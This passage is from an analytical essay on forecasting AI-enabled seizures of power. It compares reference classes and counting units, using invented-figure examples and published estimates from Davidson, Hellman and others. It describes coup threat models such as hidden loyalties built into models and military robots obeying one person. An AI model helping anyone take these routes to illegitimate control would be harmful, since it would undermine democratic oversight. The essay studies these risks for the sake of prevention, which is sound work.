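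Forecasts of an AI-enabled coup in an established democracy belong in the first column, because the conquests are weak evidence about whether people can take over their own government. Forecasts of one country using AI to dominate the rest belong in a column further to the right.

### Extinction per threatening invention

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used the same method in 2023 to estimate the chance that a dangerous invention causes human extinction. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story of how they would risk a catastrophe on that scale. He then applied the starting belief we used above, which statisticians call a Jeffreys or Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Since none of the *n* inventions he picked had caused extinction, this prior gives the next one a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1).

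He defined the cases in three ways. We worked out the number of cases from his percentages.

| What he counted | Cases | Chance of extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions, first definition | about 81 | 0.61% |
| Categories of threatening invention | about 9 | 5.0% |
| Threatening inventions, second definition | about 7 | 6.33% |

The first two rows differ only in their unit. If 81 inventions fall into nine categories, the average category holds nine inventions. After 81 inventions without an extinction, the chance that at least one of the next nine causes one is 5.1 per cent on the same prior, almost the same as the 5.0 per cent for one new category. The choice between counting inventions and counting categories therefore makes almost no difference once a forecaster has decided how many inventions AI counts as. A forecaster who treats AI as one more invention will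 say 0.6 per cent, and one who treats it as a whole new category will say 5 per cent. Both can accept the same record and still disagree about how many inventions AI counts as.

For the last row, Freitas-Groff estimated what share of today's emerging technologies have plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. The result is about a twelfth of the first count. Regrouping the 81 inventions cannot produce this number, because the second definition excludes most of them as never threatening enough. The full range of these estimates, from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent, therefore comes from the reference class.

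Freitas-Groff's formula uses the number of inventions but not the length of time people live with them. When he shortened the period from fifty years to ten, the lowest estimate fell only from 0.61 to 0.54 per cent, whereas with a constant annual hazard it would have fallen by about four fifths. The small drop probably arises because more inventions are at least ten years old than at least fifty, so the ten-year record holds about 91 cases.

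All three estimates depend heavily on the prior. Because no extinctions occurred, the numerator is only the half-extinction that the prior adds. Laplace's rule, which adds a whole one, would give 1.2, 9.1 and 11.1 per cent. Freitas-Groff warns of this and suggests treating his estimates as something like upper bounds, because they ignore that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He also calculated the true rate above which a record with no extinctions would have less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring. This was 5.5 per cent for the 81 inventions and 49 per cent for the seven, so the shorter record rules out very little.

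These estimates are of extinction and shouldn't be used as estimates of seizure. Seizures should be more common, because they require much less to go wrong. A record without any seizures is also stronger evidence of safety than a record without any extinctions, because people survive seizures and write about them. Nobody could count an extinction after it happened, so the count would be zero however dangerous past inventions had been.

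### Rising powers and war

The best-known rate per transition in politics is for war. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, led by the political scientist Graham Allison at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 16 occasions since the late fifteenth century on which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The name refers to Thucydides's claim that the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta led to the Peloponnesian War. Simply applying the 12-in-16 rate to China and the United States gives a 75 per cent chance of war.

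Allison's 16 cases vary greatly in length. The struggle between the Ottoman Empire and the Hapsburgs, with wars from 1526 to 1699, counts as one case, and so does the Anglo-Dutch rivalry, with wars from 1652 to 1674. The cases are also not independent. The Hapsburgs appear in at least three, first as the rising power against France and then as the ruling power against the Ottomans and Sweden.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, accepts that Allison's 12 wars in 16 cases would be good evidence if the cases were well chosen. If each transition had an even chance of war, 12 or more wars would occur only 3.8 per cent of the time (our arithmetic). But Hanania thinks the definitions are too vague to show which cases belong. For example, he asks why Allison leaves out the United States replacing France in Indochina when he includes Germany's rise past Britain and France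 in Europe after the Cold War.

The project was considering 14 more cases, seven of which ended in war. Adding them would lower the rate to 19 in 30, or 63 per cent. Only one in seven of the cases since the mid-twentieth century ended in war. Hanania suggests that nuclear weapons and other changes since then may have made the older cases a poor guide.

Hanania's most serious objection is that Allison selects countries that are already rivals. He compares this to picking the most aggressive people in a bar and using their record to predict whether any two strong people will fight. If China, like Japan, had grown rich without challenging the United States in Asia, there would be no case to record.

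In *Resources and Methodology*, the Belfer Center answers the general charge of selection bias by saying that the project tried to include every case since 1500, not a sample. This doesn't answer Hanania's objection, because a complete list of rivalries still leaves out every rise that never became a rivalry. The project also relied on leading historians to identify its cases, and historians probably write more about rivalries that ended in war.

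*Harvard v NYU* describes a replication of Allison's list that found 21 cases and dropped three because religious or dynastic quarrels drove them, which made them poor guides to relations between China and the United States. Allison agrees that his list is too small to support general laws.

Seizure rates calculated from lists of technological transitions are also too high, because a technology that changed who held power is more likely to be listed as a revolution than one that could have done so but didn't.

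A rate per transition also leaves out events that happen without a transition. Of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the data set the project consulted, only six met the project's criteria. Similarly, most successful coups since 1950 needed no new technology. A forecaster who uses a rate per transition for AI should add the ordinary risk of a seizure over the same years.

Converting such a rate to a yearly rate requires assuming how long a transition lasts. If the rivalry between China and the United States lasts 50 years with a constant hazard, a 75 per cent chance over the whole transition is 2.7 per cent a year, or 24 per cent over the next ten years. If it lasts 20 years, the ten-year figure is 50 per cent.

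### Measuring capability jumps

A transition can be gradual, so a forecaster who worries about one group suddenly pulling ahead might prefer to count capability jumps. AI Impacts looked for them in 38 trends from 21 case studies of technologies including bridges, telegraphs, explosives and chess programs. For each trend, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress and calculated how many years early each advance arrived. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

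They recorded jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and classed those of at least a century as large. They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| | Jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten years | 88 | 20 |
| At least a century | 39 | 15 |
| More than ten years and robust | 20 | 16 |
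| At least a century and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can cause a jump in several trends. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

The size of a jump depends on what the researcher measures and how they extend the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The first transatlantic telegraph greatly sped up short messages, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner.

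Some jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly that far without stopping. When they did so in 1919, the record speed for the crossing jumped about fourfold. Similarly, if a ruler needs AI-powered machines that can replace nearly all his soldiers, gradual improvement might make no difference for years and then suddenly make a coup possible.

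The same study gives very different jump rates depending on the unit. About 32 per cent of trends had a large robust jump somewhere in their recorded history. Such jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points and happened about once in a thousand years per trend. For a trend that gets ten new data points a year, the chance of a large robust jump in the next two years is 0.2 per cent using the rate per year and 25 per cent using the rate per data point. Neither forecast is reliable for AI, because most of the older trends had long gaps between data points, while AI researchers publish new results every few weeks.

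All these rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) reports that the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for technologies likely to have jumped. They found no jump of more than ten years in the two AI trends they examined, which were the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition up to AlexNet, an influential 2012 system.

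By our reading, none of the ten large robust jumps let a small group take over its own country, which gives a seizure rate of 4.5 per cent per jump with the same prior as before. But pyramids and long bridges were unlikely to help anyone seize power. Only four of the ten jumps had an obvious military use: the first nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, the Paris Gun that Germany used in the First World War, and the 1919 Atlantic crossing, which two airmen made in a modified bomber. If we count only those four, the rate is 10 per cent, and we can't rule out a rate as high as 53 per cent.

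### Counting recent advances in AI

Three and a half years passed between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. We can count AI progress over this period in several ways.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for o1, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for Astra. That is at least three new record-holders, and almost certainly more, since other models probably held the record in between.

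METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 8.1 doublings in three years. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is at most a third of a doubling. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so we assume one doubling every four months after March 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a similar pace.

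The table compares past exposure with expected exposure over the next two years if the recent pace continues. For Epoch's index, that pace is 14 points a year, which Epoch reported in September 2026 for the previous two years.

| Unit | Past exposure | Next two years | Ratio (*F*/*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 3.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Points on Epoch's index | 41.2 | 28 | 0.68 |
| Doublings of METR's time horizon | about 9.6 | 6 | 0.63 |
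| New record-holders | at least 3 | depends on releases | unknown |
| Jumps of more than ten years | 0 | probably 0 | undefined |

The first three units give similar ratios because both measures have risen at a fairly steady pace. Using doublings instead of years raises the expected number of events by about a tenth, and using index points instead of years raises it by about a fifth. The choice of unit would matter much more if progress sped up. If the time horizon doubled every two months, the next two years would contain 12 doublings instead of 6, and the ratio would rise to 1.25.

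The number of record-holders depends partly on how companies release their models. Progress of 28 points would produce seven new record-holders if each beat the last by four points, and 28 if each beat it by one. With an invented risk of 0.1 per cent per record-holder, the forecast would be 0.7 per cent in the first case and 2.8 per cent in the second, though the AI available at the end would be equally capable in both.

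Whether AI has jumped above its trend depends on which trend we extend. Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. We calculate that AI is now roughly two years ahead of the earlier trend of about 8 points a year. But it gained that lead gradually, and Grace notes that apparent jumps in other technologies often turn out to be the start of a faster trend. Since GPT-5, the index has risen by about 16 points a year, close to its pace since April 2024.

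Progress on individual tests can look more dramatic. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 30.2 per cent in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7 per cent for Astra, on the standard version of the test, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). If we extend the line from March to July and apply AI Impacts' method, Astra's score came about three months early. That is a small jump, and the trend is based on only two earlier scores.

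The ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used is far too high for a field that moves this fast. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A jump that large would move a model from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take about two million years. Even a one-year jump would be an eightfold increase at once, which would be alarming enough. A forecaster who kept the ten-year threshold would expect no jumps, and so no risk from them, however capable AI became.

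## Which unit fits a short period of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and some researchers expect most of that change to happen within a few years. That period would contain only a few country-years per country and a modest number of powerful people, but perhaps a century's worth of inventions. Anyone forecasting a seizure of power therefore needs a reason for choosing one of these counting units over the others.

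A good unit should pass three tests. Its rate should stay roughly steady from one period or place to the next, because the forecaster will apply it to a new one. A rate calculated from part of the record should predict the rest. And the forecaster should be able to count the units in the years ahead.

Few units do well on all three. For decades, about half of coup attempts have succeeded, so the success rate per attempt is steady, but nobody can count next decade's attempts in advance. Country-years are easy to count in advance, but the rate per country-year varies with the period. In Africa, the rate of successful coups in Powell and Thyne's list is about 3 per cent per country-year counting from 1960 and about 2 per cent counting from 2000.

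The test on unseen data works well when there are enough events. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country had four seizures in its first 50 years and five in the next 50, and that technology advanced four times as fast in the second period. At the halfway point, a forecaster who counts by years expects four more seizures, and one who counts by technological progress expects 16. If seizures occur independently, the chance of exactly five is 15.6 per cent under the first forecast and 0.1 per cent under the second, so the record favours years by about 160 to 1. Now suppose that seizures are a hundred times rarer and that the country has had none. The forecasts become 0.04 and 0.16 seizures, which give a 96 per cent and an 85 per cent chance of seeing none, so the record favours years by only 1.13 to 1. There are likewise too few AI-enabled coups on record to choose the unit this way.

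### The reference class problem

Even a steady rate describes a class of cases, and any single case belongs to many classes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a philosophers' example about a rodeo. Only ten of the 1,000 people who attended paid, including nine of the ten former Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99 per cent if we class him with the whole crowd, 10 per cent with the Scouts and 33 per cent with the Canadians. Similarly, the United States during an AI transition is an old democracy, a very rich country, a nuclear power and a country going through a technological revolution, and we have seen that the rates for such groups differ greatly.

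Philosophers used to regard this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability that gives useful guidance, including those that define a probability as a degree of belief. If nothing constrains the belief, we have little reason to act on it, and if evidence constrains it, we have to ask which evidence, and so which class. Hájek concludes that every probability is conditional. "The chance that Alfred didn't pay" is incomplete until we add a condition, such as "given that he is a Canadian". This explains why the figures for Alfred don't contradict one another, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which of them to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that the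 hard part is knowing which objective facts should shape our beliefs.

The law professor Edward Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposes choosing a reference class by predictive fit. His example is a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant wants to compare her with smokers. Using every fact about her would leave a class of one person. Cheng compares this to the trade-off statisticians face when they fit a curve to data, where a very simple curve misses the pattern and a very complicated one follows the noise.

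One common way to strike the balance is the Akaike information criterion, 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of rates we estimate and *L* is the probability of the observed data at those rates. A lower score is better. The five invented countries from the start had three successful military coups in 100 country-years. A single rate for all five scores 28.9, one rate for the three established democracies and another for the other two countries scores 25.3, and a separate rate for each country scores 30.9. Splitting the countries into two groups is therefore the best of the three options by this criterion.

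Cheng's method ranks only the classes that someone has proposed, which he thinks is enough for a court, where each side proposes one. It also relies on honest proposals. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that no such score can make up for models the analyst designed after looking at the data. In the invented record, "countries that have had a military coup" contains the same two countries as "countries that are not established democracies", so it gets the same excellent score, although it is useless for prediction.

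Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, suggests using the cases that share every feature correlated with the outcome. He says the problem is unsolved if there are too few such cases and the wider classes give different rates. Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about organizations that make thousands of predictions, such as hospitals and insurers. When two models give different predictions for many patients, a hospital can use those patients' outcomes to correct at least one model. Roth and Tolbert don't claim that this helps with a single prediction. The AI transition will probably happen only once, so we can use these methods to rule out bad units but not to identify the right one.

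### Nuclear war per year and per crisis

Forecasters of nuclear war have faced the same choice for longer. They also have no past events to count, and the danger they study is concentrated in short periods. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year by ruling out higher and lower figures. At 10 per cent a year, the world would have been extremely lucky to get through the 66 years since 1955. At 0.1 per cent, it could go about a thousand years before a war became likely. He finds that implausible, because a thousand years would include about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

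Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* uses history, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate a yearly probability of about 1.1 per cent for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. The second figure is the better one to compare with Hellman's range of about 0.3 to 3 per cent, and it is near the bottom of that range.

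But Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably held more than 10 per cent of all the risk in those 66 years. That would make it nearly 80 times as dangerous as the average month (our arithmetic), which suggests counting crises instead of years. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 escalates to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent.

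The two rates are hard to reconcile. One crisis in 66 years, with a 10 per cent chance of war, gives only 0.15 per cent a year. To get 1 per cent a year from such crises alone, two in three would have to end in war. The remaining risk must come from smaller crises, and Hellman lists six between 2001 and 2016. Each would need a risk of about 3 per cent to make up the difference (our arithmetic), which seems high for some of them, such as NATO's attack on Libya.

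The rate per crisis isn't well known either. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at one in a hundred, while Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that only a handful of crises have made nuclear use remotely plausible, so forecasters have almost nothing to check their estimates against.

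Hellman's earlier work used both units. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman 2012) splits the path to war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis over Cuba, the crisis, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. Hellman counted three potential initiating events in 50 years, or 6 per cent a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his estimates for the next two steps, a 33 per cent chance that an initiating event produces a major crisis and a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying the three gives 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. In 2008 Hellman had published a range of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent for full-scale war, which implies a chance of 10 to 50 per cent for the last step (our arithmetic). Only the first step is counted per year, while each later step is counted per occurrence of the step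 before it. A seizure of power can be split in the same way, into openings per year, attempts per opening and successes per attempt.

Hellman still prefers a constant yearly rate for forecasting. In his *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he says that this may be the only possible model, because nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. But a constant rate understates the risk when one does come. Three crises like 1962 in a single decade, at 10 per cent each, would carry a 27 per cent risk, compared with 9.6 per cent for ten years at 1 per cent a year.

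He has made an exception for a danger already under way. In 2022 he compared the normal risk of nuclear war to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war in Ukraine to playing it about once a year, which is about 17 per cent a year. At that rate, there would be a 58 per cent chance of getting through three years of war without a nuclear war, so the fact that none has happened is only weak evidence against his figure.

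Near misses can help estimate the risk of disasters this rare. Hellman's example is the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had pierced a fuel tank. The fatal crash began the same way. People worried about AI-enabled coups could also count early steps toward one, such as an executive being caught asking for hidden loyalties in a model, or an army buying robots that obey one person. These might happen often enough to give a rate before anyone completes a coup.

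### Does the risk follow the calendar?

Some seizures clearly happen at human speed. Davidson described executive coups to Filan as years of push and pull. In Venezuela, opponents jailed the head of state for a time, but he got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. If seizures need allies, elections and court rulings, a three-year transition leaves little time for one, however much technology changes.

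MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a point that supports this view, although they don't use it for that purpose. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about a period of very rapid AI progress, they note that faster technology doesn't speed up people, or the institutions people run on fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' notice of such meetings.

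"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concludes that slow institutions are a danger. It imagines that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years, with events sped up to match. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. A plotter using AI may similarly be able to act before courts and legislatures can respond, since Forethought estimates that an AI system could do a month to a year of thinking in a day.

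One argument for counting by calendar years is that planning is only part of a coup. Before a president can use robots to replace an army, a company has to build them and the army has to buy them, which takes time however quickly the coup is planned. This argument is good for seizures that go through the state's own institutions, but weaker for a group that hacks robots the army already has. At the very least, ordinary coups and executive coups would probably continue during the transition at roughly their old yearly rate.

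### Does it follow technological progress?

Forethought's three routes to a coup all depend on capabilities that don't exist yet, and its researchers think AI that improves itself might produce many of them at around the same time. If new capabilities create the opportunities for a coup, it makes sense to use AI progress as the counting unit, and a short transition could then contain a lot of risk.

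MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. They break AI's growth down into several trends. The computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Improvements made after training add perhaps another threefold, by an informal Anthropic estimate. Together, these trends have the same effect as increasing the computation more than thirtyfold a year. AI still does a small share of the world's research, so total research effort grows slowly. Once AI's share rivals that of humans, the total should grow at closer to the AI rate, and technological development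 should speed up with it.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent per ordinary year, an invented figure. If the hazard depends on calendar time, the risk over five years is 0.5 per cent. If it depends on the amount of progress, and those five years contain a century's worth at the ordinary rate, the risk is 9.5 per cent, or 19 times as high.

Past coups don't support a constant rate per unit of progress. Ward and Beger's figures show attempts becoming rarer after 2001, although technology kept advancing. A defender of the progress unit can reply that no earlier invention let a ruler do without soldiers, so what matters is progress towards that particular ability. This is plausible, but nobody has made that kind of progress before, so past coups can't supply the rate and the 0.1 per cent has to come from judgement.

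It is also unclear how much progress to count. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. If the transition brought a century of progress in software but only 20 years of progress in building robots, the same hazard would give a 9.5 per cent chance of a coup that needs only software and a 2.0 per cent chance of one that needs a robot army.

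So far there is little sign of a tenfold or twentyfold acceleration. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities sped up in 2024 but has risen at a fairly steady pace since. The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. If progress continues at less than twice the ordinary pace, five years will contain less than ten years of progress, and the risk in our example will be below 1 per cent. This evidence doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect the big acceleration after AI's research effort rivals that of humans.

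### Does it follow the people with access?

If the unit is the person, each person with access to the strongest systems counts as a separate source of danger. This fits the idea that many potential seizers are opportunists, because access gives them their chance. The unit is also easy to count today, since only a few people run the leading projects.

The rate per person is unlikely to stay steady. Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if there is only one frontier project, so the danger could rise as the number of people with access falls. One remedy is to count only people with a large lead over everyone else, and only for as long as they hold it. Three company chiefs who each hold such a lead for a year would then count the same as one chief who holds it for three years. That probably understates the danger from the one chief, who would have more time to turn the lead into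 control of an army. Counting people is therefore most useful for looking a year or two ahead, when we roughly know who they will be and how large their leads are.

### Is the transition one event with one chance?

Perhaps the outcome depends on a few early decisions. If a government requires its military robots to obey the law before they replace soldiers, the danger may stay low for decades. If the robots obey the president, a seizure may follow whether the transition takes three years or thirty. Years of the same transition would also share the factors that make it dangerous, such as whether anyone can detect hidden loyalties, so they aren't separate trials. Counting the whole transition as one trial has the large advantage that a forecaster doesn't need to know how long it will last.

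The nuclear record is a warning about counting a whole transition as one event with one chance. Someone who counted the arrival of nuclear weapons that way could have declared the danger over when the American monopoly ended in 1949. But Hellman's estimates put a large share of the risk in October 1962, and the rest is still accumulating. The best reply is that AI might settle who holds power in a way that nuclear weapons never did. If the transition ended with strong protections, or with several groups able to stop one another, little danger would remain. Counting one chance is right only to the extent that this happens, and even then the rate per past transition is very uncertain.

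### Combining the answers

Each of these views is probably partly right, and we can add them together:

P = 1 − (1 − *q*) × exp(−(*aT* + *bG* + *cM*))

*T* is the number of years, *G* is the amount of progress measured in ordinary years, and *M* is the number of people with access multiplied by the years they have it. *a*, *b* and *c* are the hazards per unit of *T*, *G* and *M*, and *q* is the one-off chance that comes with the transition itself.

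In ordinary times, a year contains one year of progress and a steady number of powerful people. From past data we can therefore estimate at most the total hazard per year, not how it divides between *a*, *b* and *c*. The division matters a great deal when progress speeds up. Suppose the total hazard is 0.1 per cent per ordinary year and the five-year transition contains a century of progress, ignoring *c* and *q* for now. If all the hazard follows the calendar, the risk is 0.5 per cent. If a tenth of it follows progress, the risk is 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the calendar estimate, and if half does, it is 5.1 per cent.

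The next table uses invented inputs to compare a transition of 3 years with one of 30, each containing a century of progress, and one leading country with two. In ordinary times, five people per country are in a position to seize power, and the rates for years, progress and people each give a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. During the transition, ten people per country are in that position. The one-off chance is 5 per cent. In the last row, 40 per cent of the ordinary risk depends on years, 40 per cent on progress and 20 per cent on people, and the one-off chance is 2 per cent because the other terms account for part of the risk.

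| What the risk follows | 3 years, one country | 30 years, one country | 3 years, two countries | 30 years, two countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Progress | 9.5% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| People with access | 0.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| One chance | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All four combined | 6.1% | 8.1% | 10.0% | 13.8% |

For one country, the forecasts based on a single unit differ by a factor of more than 30 over three years but only about three over thirty years, so the choice of unit matters most when the transition is short. In the combined forecast, almost all the risk in a three-year transition comes from progress and the one-off chance. A forecaster who expects a short transition should therefore focus more on those two numbers than on the historical rate of coups per year.

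The combined formula counts the amount of progress but ignores its speed, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's main worry. A legislature with thirty years could change the law after a failed coup attempt, but it could hardly do so in three. If the faster pace makes each unit of progress 50 per cent more dangerous, the three-year forecast for one country rises from 6.1 to 7.9 per cent, almost the same as the thirty-year forecast.

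Adding a second leading country raises the combined forecast because there are two governments to take over, and the table treats them as independent, which they wouldn't be. Rivalry might push both armies to deploy robots without proper safeguards, which would raise the risk further. But if competition between the two halved the danger from progress in each, the three-year risk of a seizure in either would be 6.3 per cent, about the same as with one leading country. A single leader may also be worse in a way these percentages don't measure. Forethought thinks that people who seized power in a country far ahead in AI might go on to control the rest of the world.

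### Seizures that nobody can reverse

Most historical coups were reversible. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. The officers needed other people to keep the country running. Davidson thinks powerful AI could remove this check by replacing the people who refused to cooperate, and Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely.

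Suppose that a country faces a 1 per cent chance of a seizure each year and, after a seizure, a 10 per cent chance of recovering each year. The chance that the country is under illegitimate rule is 6.1 per cent after ten years and levels off at 9.1 per cent. If it can never recover, the chance is 9.5 per cent after ten years and 63 per cent after a hundred, and it keeps rising. The chances in the two cases are close at first because there has been little time to recover.

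If seizures are reversible, it makes sense to ask about the risk this year, because any seizure eventually ends. If they are permanent, what matters is whether one ever happens. A constant yearly hazard, however small, makes a seizure certain eventually. The total chance stays below 100 per cent only if the hazard falls fast enough. For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a year that halves every ten years gives a total chance of 13.4 per cent.

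Counting per transition removes part of the disagreement about time. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over three years is 3.5 per cent a year, and over thirty years it is 0.35 per cent a year. The yearly rates differ tenfold, but someone who cares about permanent seizures should be equally worried by both. A rate per transition directly gives the total risk during the transition, though the forecaster still has to add whatever risk remains afterwards.

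Protection can also become permanent. Suppose each year brings a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible seizure and a 10 per cent chance that the country puts lasting safeguards in place. The chance that the seizure comes first is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1 per cent. If AI speeds up both tenfold, the chance stays at 9.1 per cent, so counting in years or in progress gives the same answer. But if seizures follow technological progress while safeguards still depend on elections, courts and legislation, a tenfold speed-up raises the chance to 50 per cent. If AI speeds up only the safeguards, for example by making hidden loyalties easy to detect, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

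## How much of the disagreement comes from the unit

Few people have published a numerical estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled seizure of power. Those who have define the event differently, cover different periods and rarely name a counting unit, so we have to convert their figures before comparing them.

### The published estimates

In July 2025 Tom Davidson told Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, that he would guess the chance of a power seizure in the United States over the next thirty years is about 10 per cent. On existing political trends without AI, he would guess around 2 per cent. The institute published the interview as *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), and The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* has the transcript. Asked about the next five years, Davidson gave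 no number, but he said he would see no risk that soon if AI could not speed up AI research. He could not rule out a scenario in which companies automate that research within three years, a few people control superintelligent systems a year later, and a seizure follows within another year.

In August he gave Filan 10 per cent again, this time without a time period, and called the figure "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will build superintelligent AI and that their chief executives will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as building in hidden loyalties before anyone imposes checks, or that the plan would then work technically. He suggested two steps of 40 per cent each, which multiply to 16 per cent, and treated that as roughly 10. Then he wondered whether to go higher, because a head of state could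 seize power by a separate route. If each route had a 16 per cent chance and they were independent, the total would be 29 per cent. His reasoning in this one answer therefore fits any figure from 10 to 29 per cent, without a change of unit.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenarios, published its team's guesses at the probability that a company chief uses AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world, assuming AI systems don't themselves take over. The team would give a higher probability for a group of people acting together.

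The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) concerns an outcome that falls short of a seizure but would make one easier. The central forecast fell during 2025.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | Judgement | 10% |
| Davidson, August 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Not stated | Chain of steps | 10% |
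| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Company chief becomes world dictator | Not stated; assumes no AI takeover | Team members' guesses | 2–20% |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | AI company is a military power | Five years after AGI | 55 forecasters | 10% (range 5–26%) |
| will_aldred's question, November 2025 | AI company is a military power | Five years after AGI | 59 forecasters | 6% |

We know of no 2026 source that puts a percentage on the chance of a power seizure. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) comes closest. It discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The post argues that such models shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause serious disruption at a moment of political crisis. It also raises the concern that Anthropic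 alone chose which companies could use Mythos to repair their own systems first. These arguments support a higher estimate, but a reader who starts at 10 per cent can't tell from them whether to move to 11 or to 30.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026, and 75 per cent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. That figure is the share of experts who hold this view, not the probability that it is right, and a company can have a great deal of leverage over a government without replacing it.

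### One question in every unit

We can compare the rates from the earlier sections by converting each one to the probability that a small group seizes lasting control of the United States within ten years. A forecast for China would need a different definition, since Davidson thinks an AI-enabled coup there might only cement the existing system.

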